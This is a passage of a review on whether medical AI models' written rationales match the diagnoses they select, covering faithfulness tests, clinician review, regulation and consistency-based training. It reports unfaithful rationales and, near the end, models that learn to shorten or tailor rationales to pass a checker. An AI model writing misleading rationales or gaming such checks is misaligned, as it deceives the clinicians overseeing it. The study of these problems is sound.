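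Rerunning the unchanged question is a minimal control, because even a harmless edit can change a model's answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions where gender had no clinical relevance, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, altering about the same share of the text, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the paraphrase test, the result of the gender swap would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

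In another experiment, they compared edits to patient descriptions with both kinds of control. The edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, but it also had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only two of those 14. They found that answers changed more often as paraphrases altered more of the text. Bolla and colleagues' paraphrases rewrote whole questions, so they probably set too high a baseline for removing a short phrase. A paraphrase of matching length would be a fairer control.

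In the newborn case, one of the three paraphrases also changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, from A to C. If any edit had a one-in-three chance of changing this answer, at least three of five edits would change it about 21% of the time. Three paraphrases are too few to estimate that chance well, but a score of 0.60 on one question is weak evidence that the model used the concepts it cited.

### Why wrong answers score higher

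Correct answers had lower scores (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call a correctness paradox. In their view, models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons. They make a similar argument about consistency, because scores also tended to be lower on questions where a model repeated the same answer (a rank correlation of −0.466).

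Uncertainty could produce both patterns. Suppose a model selects embolism in 95% of runs for one patient, but for a harder patient it selects pneumonia in 60% and embolism in 40%. Two runs would differ 9.5% of the time for the first patient (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and 48% of the time for the second (2 × 0.60 × 0.40), so removing concepts that have no effect would still give scores of about 0.10 and 0.48. If models are less certain when they are wrong, wrong answers will score higher even if models use their cited concepts equally for right and wrong answers.

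Shen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when people judged the traces. Annotators marked 23% of traces with correct answers as unfaithful (185 of 790), compared with 52% of traces with wrong answers (204 of 393). The questions covered logic, mathematics, factual knowledge and biology. The annotators looked for visible signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations, which may be easier to spot in a trace that ends in an error. Because the earlier measure is sensitive to unstable answers and this one to visibly poor reasoning, neither result settles whether correct answers come with more faithful rationales.

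The reported disagreement between models' rationales has a similar weakness. Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, which Bolla and colleagues interpret as agreement without shared reasoning. But when they asked the same model again, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how they label or select concepts on a given run.

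### When several findings support the same diagnosis

Even with a proper control, an unchanged answer wouldn't prove that a finding was irrelevant. The invented patient has a Wells score of 6, and embolism counts as likely above 4. Removing either the surgery or the fast pulse lowers the score to 4.5, which doesn't change the conclusion, so a test that removes one finding at a time would class both as unused. Removing both lowers the score to 3, and embolism no longer counts as likely.

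Good diagnoses often rest on overlapping evidence of this kind, so they don't depend on any single finding. Redundancy could also explain why symptoms had the lowest share of causal concepts in Bolla and colleagues' results, at 19.2%, compared with 31.8% for anatomical concepts. Patients often have several related symptoms, so one can make up for the loss of another.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on how often an edit should change the answer. They altered medical questions by, for example, changing the patient's age, negating a finding or replacing "mild" with "severe". Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions. In 98.5% of these, both judged either that the original answer still held or that the case was ambiguous. A model that kept its answer was therefore usually giving a defensible response.

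Xu and colleagues altered a detail in each question and checked whether the model's new trace mentioned it. In 72.9% of cases, across 11 models, the trace didn't mention the altered detail and the answer didn't change. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and again selected acetazolamide.

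That trace failed to follow the question. But a sound trace can omit a changed age or sex that doesn't affect the diagnosis, and this measure counts that omission the same way. Clinicians would need to mark which altered details a good rationale should mention before the 72.9% could be used as a rate of unfaithfulness.

Removing several findings together would also help separate redundant from irrelevant evidence. Another option is to measure the probability of each answer, since a finding can make a diagnosis more likely without deciding it. Yang and colleagues found in simulations that such probabilities revealed effects far more reliably than counts of changed answers, but many closed models don't give researchers access to the probabilities.

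*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps to predict its answers to similar questions. It takes these questions from real datasets instead of making artificial edits, so the comparison cases are realistic. The explanations did help. In medicine, if a model attributes its diagnosis to recent surgery, the explanation should help a reader predict how the model will diagnose a similar patient who hasn't had surgery. An explanation can pass this test even if the model chose its answer before writing the explanation.

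### Changing the trace instead of the case

Xu and colleagues also tested more directly how much the written reasoning influenced the answer. They removed the answer from the end of a trace, then either cut the trace in half, deleted a step, replaced a key word, added a neutral sentence or swapped the order of two steps. The model continued from the altered trace with the question still visible. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of them the change was at most 1.6 percentage points.

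The researchers conclude that the traces are largely decorative, but overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become correct as become wrong. The models could also have corrected the altered reasoning as they continued, or solved the problem again from the question. The experiment shows that the models didn't depend on the exact text the researchers altered, but it doesn't rule out that the reasoning they wrote afterwards influenced their answers.

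The trace can also be redundant with the case. Suppose the case adds 2.0 to the log-odds of embolism over pneumonia and the trace adds another 1.5. The probability of embolism is then about 97% with the trace and 88% without it. The model would nearly always select embolism in either condition, although the trace made the diagnosis considerably more certain.

In a further test, the nine open models without special training for reasoning answered the questions directly. Their median accuracy was only 0.4 points lower with reasoning than without it, which Xu and colleagues take as more evidence that the traces contribute little. But accuracy with reasoning was 12.1 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B, so asking these two models to reason seems to have changed many of their answers for the worse.

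Most of the models in this study have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the three closed ones are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. After each edit, the researchers stored only the closed models' answers, so they couldn't check whether the new traces mentioned the altered details. The results may not apply to larger models that write much longer traces.

### What clinical studies have not measured

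In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed tools for judging a model's clinical reasoning and found faithfulness to be the weakest area. They identified only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed reasoning steps to test their influence. Theirs was a narrative review in which one person screened the sources, and it doesn't discuss the experiments by Bolla and colleagues or Xu and colleagues. Its statements about missing research therefore apply only to the literature it covered.

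In that literature, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that traced how reasoning influences the diagnosis through a model's internal states. Such a study could alter the activations that represent a conclusion in the written reasoning, leave the text and the case unchanged, and test whether the diagnosis changes. They also found no clinical study that compared the reasoning a model writes with the reasoning its internal states suggest.

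The clinical ablation study that Jiang and colleagues identified used multiple-choice questions, as did the two that their review leaves out. They call for tests on free-text diagnoses and on patient records that accumulate over time. In these records, a later result can overturn an earlier one, so a rationale may cite a finding that no longer applies. A test would need to show whether the outdated finding influenced the diagnosis or only appeared in the rationale.

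## What does a mismatch do to a clinician's review?

A clinician can notice a mismatch only if the screen shows enough of the model's output to reveal it. Some systems display the selected diagnosis without the rationale, some do the reverse, and some replace the rationale with a summary.

### One output on four screens

Take the invented patient with the knee replacement, whose trace argues for embolism while the answer field says pneumonia.

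If the screen shows only the answer, her doctor reads "pneumonia" and has no hint that the model's reasoning supported a different diagnosis. He may still reject it because she has no fever and a clear chest X-ray, but he has to work that out from the chart. This display is sometimes deliberate. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, a 2026 study in a primary care clinic, the researchers withheld the model's reasoning traces from physicians, largely because they were too long to read before seeing the patient.

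If the screen shows only the rationale, the doctor reads a sound argument for embolism, agrees, and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries. The mismatch does no harm as long as nothing else uses the answer field.

When the diagnosis and the reasoning trace are both available, a doctor who reads the trace to its conclusion can see that it names a different disease. But a doctor who reads "pneumonia" first and finds it plausible may never open the trace. If the mismatch is implicit, the trace also concludes pneumonia, and the doctor has to weigh the findings himself to see that they favor embolism.

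A summary has the least predictable effect of any display. One written from the trace alone would probably keep embolism as the conclusion, so the clinician could still see the conflict with the answer. A summarizer that also receives the answer may reconcile the two by writing "Sudden breathlessness and chest pain after surgery, most consistent with pneumonia." That sentence removes the explicit mismatch and omits the clear X-ray, which could have exposed an implicit one.

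Chat products often summarize or hide a model's intermediate steps, as Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Chain Breaks*. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), researchers also used summaries. They condensed the reasoning of several diagnostic agents into one final trace, and physicians chose which of two such traces gave them more confidence. The physicians were judging the summaries, which may agree with the diagnosis even if the original reasoning did not.

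### When software acts on the answer

A screen that shows only the rationale becomes dangerous when software uses the selected diagnosis, which the doctor can't see. Suppose the model argues for embolism but selects pneumonia. The doctor reads the argument and clicks "accept", and the software adds pneumonia to the problem list and opens a set of antibiotic orders. The log records that a physician approved pneumonia, although he believes he approved embolism.

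Once a doctor approves a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia, the error can spread. The next doctor finds pneumonia in the record with a colleague's approval. If the hospital runs the model again the following day, the case description includes pneumonia as an existing diagnosis, which may bias the new answer toward pneumonia.

Clinician review doesn't reliably stop bad recommendations from reaching the record. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real-world deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

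### Should the reviewer trust the answer or the rationale?

When the stated and selected diagnoses are different diseases, at most one of them can be the correct main diagnosis, and both may be wrong.

Suppose a hospital flags 40 genuine mismatches. The selected diagnosis is right in 15, the stated diagnosis in another 15, and neither in the last 10. Suppose also that a clinician who reassesses the patient from the chart reaches the right diagnosis 80% of the time when the model named it somewhere, and 50% of the time when it didn't. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

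| Policy | Selected right (15 cases) | Stated right (15 cases) | Neither right (10 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the answer | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 (37.5%) |
| Always trust the rationale | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 (37.5%) |
| Reassess from the chart | 12 | 12 | 5 | 29 (72.5%) |

A clinician who only picks between the model's two diagnoses can diagnose at most 30 of the 40 patients correctly, because the other ten have something else. Clinicians who reassess the patients can find the right diagnosis for some of those ten, though seeing two confident suggestions may make it harder to think of a third.

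Reassessment doesn't always win. Let *s*, *t* and *n* be the shares of cases in which the selected diagnosis, the stated diagnosis and neither is right, and let $r_s$, $r_t$ and $r_n$ be the clinician's accuracy in each group. The expected accuracy of each policy is

$$\text{answer}=s,\qquad \text{rationale}=t,\qquad \text{reassessment}=s\,r_s+t\,r_t+n\,r_n$$

If the selected diagnosis were right in 34 of the 40 cases, the diagnosis stated in the rationale were right in three, and neither were right in the other three, always accepting the selected diagnosis would give 34 correct diagnoses. The same clinician would get about 31 right.

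At ten minutes per case, reassessing the original 40 takes 400 minutes and yields 14 more correct diagnoses than either shortcut, or about 29 minutes per additional correct diagnosis. Some errors are also much worse than others. If missing an embolism is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the doctor should order the scan whenever the probability *p* of embolism satisfies $10p>1-p$, or is above about 9%. In the invented case, he could therefore have good reason to scan even if he believes the answer field is usually right.

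Nobody appears to have measured all these proportions for medical models, but the mammography results from Nam and colleagues suggest that the balance between *s* and *t* varies a great deal. For MedGemma-4B on the RSNA collection, the answer alone was right in about 8% of outputs and the explanation alone in about 2%, so trusting the answer would have been the better shortcut. For Lingshu-7B on EMBED, the explanation was often right when the answer was wrong, so trusting the explanation would have worked far better.

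The clinician's accuracy on flagged cases is also unknown. It may be lower than usual if models contradict themselves mostly on difficult patients.

### How wrong advice affects clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and discount evidence against them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested BI-RADS categories, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

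According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomized study (*JAMA*, 2023) that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Newer trials use language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a randomized trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The trial compared erroneous with error-free advice in Pakistan in summer 2025, according to its abstract, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model.

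The available results come from a newsletter, AI-Rx, and should be treated with caution. It reports an average accuracy of 73.3% for physicians who received model advice with errors in three of six cases, and 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. It calls this a 14-point drop, although the two averages differ by 11.6 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points. Both groups had access to the model, so the comparison measures the effect of its errors. It doesn't test whether showing the model's reasoning would have helped.

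In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians, but biased responses greatly reduced this benefit, and additional chain-of-thought reasoning did not restore it.

Reviewers do catch some errors. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, and the paper concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified them. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed, since it is based on their own reports.

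### Do explanations help clinicians reject a wrong diagnosis?

No published study appears to have deliberately shown clinicians a rationale that supports one diagnosis alongside a different selected diagnosis. The closest experiments vary whether an explanation is factually correct or whether evidence seems to support the answer.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

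Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when its text explanation was relatively accurate than when they saw no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave a highly rated explanation. True statements about the image seem to have made the false conclusion more believable.

The model wrote each explanation to support the finding it had already predicted, so these were not mismatches in the sense used here. Readers might have been more wary if the text had supported a different disease. Participants ranked text as the best kind of explanation on average, yet when the advice was wrong, they were less accurate with text alone than with a heat map or with both.

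A more recent experiment had more favorable results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The output was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

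Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI, and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the plain format and 65% with the ranked list (counting only its top diagnosis). The benefit remained in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, though this excluded the cases where the format most affected the advice.

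The study also reports how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model:

| GPT-4's output | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |

The middle column comes closest to being evidence on mismatches, but it rests on very few cases. GPT-4's plain diagnosis was wrong in only five of the 20 cases. With 24 radiologists in that group, the published percentages are consistent with a correct explanation in two of those five cases and an incorrect one in the other three. The ranked list was wrong in seven cases. Some of these cases might also have been so hard that radiologists would have made the same error unaided.

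A correct explanation can fail to reveal a mismatch. If an accurate description of a scan fits two diseases equally well, it gives the reader no reason to reject the wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues found no correct explanations paired with wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. They say they expected this because they had prompted it to produce an explanation that led to its diagnosis. But there were only four wrong diagnoses in that format, so the result is weak evidence of how often mismatches occur.

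### When the evidence seems to support the answer

Physicians are much more willing to reject an answer when they think the evidence doesn't support it, even if the answer is right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. The researchers told them to judge support regardless of whether they thought CORA's answer was correct.

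CORA raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led physicians to correct 110 answers and to abandon 23 that had been right. Their judgment of the sources was closely tied to what they did:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician initially wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
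| CORA wrong, physician initially right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always kept their own correct one, but they also rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases. A visible mismatch might similarly make doctors more likely to reject the selected diagnosis, whether it is wrong or right.

The study can't establish that perceived support caused these choices. A physician who already finds CORA's answer convincing may read an ambiguous source as supporting it, despite the instruction. Randomly changing the sources while keeping the answer fixed would separate the two explanations.

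The results also show why a lack of support isn't enough reason to discard an answer. Three physicians rated the sources for 192 questions. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 questions where most of them found a supporting source, and on 25 of the other 38. Rejecting every unsupported answer would have discarded 25 correct answers to avoid 13 errors. A source that fails to support an answer is different from a rationale that supports another disease, so answers could be wrong more often in a true mismatch.

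### Can readers find a contradiction?

People asked to look for errors find many contradictions but not all. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 crowd workers on moral judgments about pictures and short descriptions. Each worker saw one AI judgment with its reasoning, which the researchers had either left unchanged or altered by adding a contradiction, leaving something out or making up a detail. Workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

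Reviewers reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 39.4% of those with an omission and 15.5% of the clean ones. Some contradictions were conclusions that the earlier steps did not support, as in some mismatches. Omissions are more like a rationale that leaves out a clear X-ray and then names pneumonia. Confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording.

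Workers who agreed with the AI's judgment were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. This is only a correlation, and finding an error could have made workers less likely to agree. But if agreement reduces scrutiny, a doctor who already suspects pneumonia would be especially likely to miss the mismatch when the model selects pneumonia but its rationale supports embolism.

Clinicians know more about their patients than these workers could about a fictional scenario, but they are busier, and nobody prompts them to look for a contradiction in every case. If contradictions were rare, readers who flagged errors as often as these workers did would raise mostly false alarms.

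Long traces are harder to review. Before designing a tool for inspecting traces, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, aged 21 to 31, and asked them to find and explain the errors in a flawed trace. Many described such traces as too long, repetitive and badly organized, and four said they couldn't follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. The tasks weren't clinical, and the sample was too small to show how common these difficulties are. Still, a doctor would face the same problem with a trace in which the model argues for embolism, returns to pneumonia, then changes course again.

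The tool marks suspected errors and links each step to the steps it depends on. In interviews, 16 university participants rated it highly for locating errors in long traces. On 13 labeled traces, its detector found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its flags were correct, so users still had many false flags to check.

A reader short of time might judge a trace by its form, such as whether it lists alternatives and weighs findings against each. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) offers some evidence on how form relates to accuracy. Patel converted 750 traces from five models into diagrams linking findings to diagnoses, then compared the diagrams from pairs of models on the same case. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average similarity was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong.

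Neither figure compares a correct trace with an incorrect one, so correct and incorrect reasoning could still look completely different, even if the traces within each group are similar. The score also contains almost no medical content. Patel calculates that overlap between the findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3% of its value, while most of the rest came from the general shape of the diagrams. He didn't compare the diagnosis a trace supports with the one the model selected, so a reviewer can't use the scores to detect a mismatch.

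### What happens when the reviewer corrects the model

A doctor who notices the conflict may tell the model to try again, but how much this helps seems to depend on what the doctor says. Chen, Jiang and colleagues replayed hospital admissions and other cases in stages, so that AI systems had to make decisions with only the information available at each point. At a system's first important error, they continued the same case with different kinds of feedback. In one version, they told the system only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, gave the corrected action and stated the clinical reason. Annotators with clinical backgrounds, who didn't know which feedback the system had received, rated what happened next in 150 such events.

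| Outcome | Told to reconsider | Given a detailed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

With a detailed correction, only 39.6% of events ended with the error resolved, an acceptable decision and no new unsafe problem. The correction worked about as well in ordinary prose as in a structured format, so the clinical content seems to have mattered more than the format.

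The researchers suggest that systems may keep following a correction after the evidence has changed. In the invented case, the doctor might explain why the findings favor embolism and tell the model to recommend a scan and treatment. If the next day's scan shows no clot, the model might still recommend treating one. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a detailed correction and 13% after a bare rejection. This difference fits the researchers' explanation but leaves most of the problems unexplained.

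The errors in this study were unsafe or unacceptable clinical decisions, and the researchers didn't select them for a conflict between rationale and answer. A mismatch might be easier to repair, since the trace sometimes already contains the right diagnosis. The feedback went to the AI systems, so the study doesn't measure how well clinicians notice errors or write corrections.

A model that changes its answer may also be repeating the clinician's opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 model configurations difficult published cases, with and without a simulated clinician's opinion, and prompted them to do their own analysis. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it, and 5.4 points less often when the list left it out.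 The effect of misleading opinions ranged from a 29.8-point loss for GPT-4o to almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro with its high reasoning setting.

If a doctor writes "I think this is pneumonia" and the model then drops its argument for embolism, the doctor has removed the mismatch but has not gained an independent second opinion. Lopez and colleagues tested telling the model that the clinician was uncertain. In all three models they tested this way, it recovered accuracy lost to misleading opinions.

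### What the law expects of a review

In the United States, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them for a diagnosis or treatment decision. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images.

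The provision doesn't mention reasoning traces or require a rationale to match the selected diagnosis, but a mismatch makes it unclear what counts as the "basis". If the software recommends treatment for pneumonia but displays an argument for embolism, the doctor can review the argument without learning why the software recommended treating pneumonia. One could reply that the doctor can still check the recommendation against the patient's findings, which the software also displays. Even a matching rationale may leave out what influenced the answer, and it is unclear from the provision's wording whether that matters.

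Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which can include diagnostic software, so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

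Article 14 doesn't mention mismatches either. A doctor would struggle to interpret the output correctly if the screen hid the answer field while software acted on it, and an override button wouldn't help if he thought he was approving a different diagnosis. Chen, Jiang and colleagues argue that organizations often treat the power to accept or reject an output as sufficient oversight. In their experiment, rejection without an explanation left about three-quarters of the original errors unresolved.

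## What reduces mismatches, and what should happen when one is found?

Most attempts to reduce mismatches change the model's training. They usually start from reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward, which ignores the trace. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely, including their traces, and the others less likely.

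Suppose one output for the invented patient gives a sound rationale for pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, but selects pneumonia. It earns no reward, so training discourages the sound rationale along with the wrong answer. An output that selects embolism after a rationale for pneumonia earns the full reward, so training reinforces a bad rationale.

### What an outcome-only reward does

In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images and videos. They took a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already learned from worked examples and trained it further with GRPO on 9,200 questions. Average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 61.5% on three video benchmarks and from 56.8% to 58.3% on two mathematics benchmarks. But the reasoning trace and the answer agreed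 less often on both benchmarks where they measured agreement, MathVista (mathematics) and MMVU (video).

Two medical studies found the same pattern. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA, and Zhang and colleagues trained the much smaller MedAD-R1 on questions about medical images. The table gives each model's consistency rate, with its accuracy in parentheses:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only reward | Training that also targets consistency |
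|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 85.2% (68.0%) | 81.3% (70.4%) | 87.5% (71.5%) |
| MMVU | 82.3% (61.3%) | 79.7% (60.8%) | 82.8% (65.6%) |
| MedQA | 88.7% (49.4%) | 81.3% (63.6%) | 89.5% (66.2%) |
| Medical images | 94.35% (90.89%) | 93.71% (92.76%) | 97.26% (95.12%) |

The drop in consistency between rationale and answer is only 0.64 points on medical images. Zhang and colleagues report a single training seed for their main model, so a repeat might not show a drop at all. The 7.4-point drop on MedQA is more convincing. Even there, outcome-only training improved accuracy and raised the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning from 42.5% to 57.8%.

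More training of the same kind doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected about 719,000 outputs from the early, middle and late stages of training four models on visual tasks, and had GPT-5 compare each reasoning trace with its answer. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew.

### How MedAD-R1 rewards consistency

Zhang and colleagues give equal weight to format, accuracy and the quality of the reasoning. MedGemma-4B makes five yes-or-no judgments about the reasoning:

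- The image supports the evidence described.
- The reasoning addresses the question.
- The reasoning supports the selected answer.
- It contains no invented findings.
- It doesn't contradict itself or the answer.

Let *F* be 1 if the output has the required format and *A* be 1 if the answer is correct (each is 0 otherwise), and let *k* be the number of judgments the reasoning passes. The reward is

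$$R=\frac{1}{3}F+\frac{1}{3}A+\frac{1}{3}A\cdot\frac{k}{5}$$

A well-formed, correct answer gets 1.0 if the reasoning passes all five judgments and about 0.87 if it passes three. A well-formed wrong answer gets 0.33 however good its reasoning is, because *A* is 0, which makes the last term 0.

A correct answer with a rationale for another disease should fail at least two of the judgments, those on support and contradiction. If it passes the other three, it loses only 0.13. MedAD-R1 generates four outputs per question, and whether training discourages the mismatch depends on how the other outputs score. If all three are flawless, the group's average is 0.97, so the mismatch scores below average and becomes less likely. But if two are flawless and the third is wrong, the average is 0.80, and training reinforces the mismatch because it scores above average.

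The reward is also the same for every wrong answer. A model that argues soundly for embolism but selects pneumonia receives 0.33, the same as if it had argued for pneumonia.

Even so, adding the reasoning score cut the share of inconsistent outputs from 6.3% to 2.7%. In three other small models, the full training raised consistency by 3 to 4 points over supervised training alone, and all four models also improved on images from outside sources. However, Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy reward without the reasoning score on only one model. They also added all five judgments at once, so their results can't show which one reduced the mismatches.

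### Shuffling the answer options

Huang and colleagues use a different test in their method, ACRE. After the model writes a trace and an answer, they shuffle the options, give the trace back to the model and ask for a second answer. If embolism moves from C to A, a trace that names embolism still leads to the right option, but one that only concludes "C" may not.

ACRE adds a bonus of 1 to the usual reward if both answers are correct, 0.9 if only one is, 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice, and 0 if it gives two different wrong answers. A sound trace that happens to end in a wrong answer therefore still earns a bonus of 0.9 if it leads to the right answer on the second try.

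Consistency recovered to slightly above its level before reinforcement learning. ACRE had a larger effect on whether answers stayed the same after the options were shuffled. On MMVU, 31.4% stayed the same before reinforcement learning, 49.8% with the outcome-only reward and 74.6% with ACRE. On another video benchmark, TempCompass, ACRE reached only 17.3%, so most answers still depended on the order of the options. In a comparison on a smaller training set, the second answer increased computing time by about a quarter.

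A stable answer doesn't prove that the trace supports it, because the model still sees the video or image when it answers the second time and could reach the same answer while ignoring the trace.

### Penalizing the mismatch directly

In *CLARITY*, Lin and colleagues use a small general-purpose model to list the options endorsed in the trace, and a program compares these with the answer. The first stage of training uses 500 questions and rewards the model being trained for discussing the options one at a time, which makes its judgments easier to read. The second stage drops this requirement. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 point if the endorsed options differ from the model's answer or the small model can't identify any.

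These rules treat mismatches much more harshly than MedAD-R1's do. The next table assumes well-formed outputs with no other faults, and that a mismatch fails exactly two of MedAD-R1's judgments:

| Output | MedAD-R1 reward | CLARITY reward, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, rationale agrees | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correct answer, mismatch | 0.87 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, rationale agrees | 0.33 | 0 |
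| Wrong answer, mismatch | 0.33 | −1 |

Lin and colleagues also made the training questions harder by splitting easy ones into separate statements and recombining them. On MedQA, this alone raised consistency from 81.3% to 89.0%, nearly as much as the two-stage training with its consistency penalty, which alone reached 89.3%. Using both raised it to 89.5%. On the legal exam, consistency reached only 75.3% with harder questions, compared with 93.8% with the two-stage training.

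A different baseline had the highest consistency on MedQA of the models trained in the study, at 96.4%. In this baseline, the small model rewarded only responses it judged free of any error. The baseline's accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 66.2% for CLARITY, so a hospital that chose between the two by consistency alone would get the less accurate one.

### Does the model learn to write rationales that fit its answers?

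A model can remove a mismatch by basing its diagnosis on its rationale, or by choosing the diagnosis first and writing a rationale to match. A reward for agreement between rationale and diagnosis is the same either way, and the second method may be easier to learn.

Lin and colleagues found that models adapt their writing to the checker. When they skipped the first stage of training, responses became much shorter and more superficial, and the researchers suggest the model may have been leaving complex reasoning out of its responses to avoid penalties. Quality also fell when they used a checker with 1.5 billion parameters, which caught 40% of inconsistencies, compared with 94% for the 7-billion-parameter one. With a checker based on fixed text patterns, the model wrote shorter responses to match the patterns, and accuracy fell by 11.4%.

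Tying the rationale to something other than the model's own answer makes it harder for the model to invent a rationale that fits that answer. MedAD-R1's reward requires the image to support the findings, so the model can't get the full reward by inventing a shadow on the lung to justify pneumonia. After the full training, independent judges found that the image supported the reasoning in 97.4% of ratings, up from 95.2% after supervised training alone. For CT scans, *Med3D-R1* (2026) rewards reasoning traces that are similar in meaning to the radiologist's report.

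The correct answer can also serve as this outside reference. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), which concerns locating objects in images, rewards a reasoning trace according to how likely it makes the correct answer. Rewarding how likely the trace makes the model's own answer would also reward confident mistakes, because that likelihood mainly reflects whether the answer fits the trace.

Using separate judges for training and evaluation also guards against a model that has learned only to score well with one particular judge. The three-judge panel that measured MedAD-R1's consistency doesn't include MedGemma-4B. Lin and colleagues also used a different model for evaluation, DeepSeek-V3, although its consistency ratings correlated only moderately with a human rater's (0.61).

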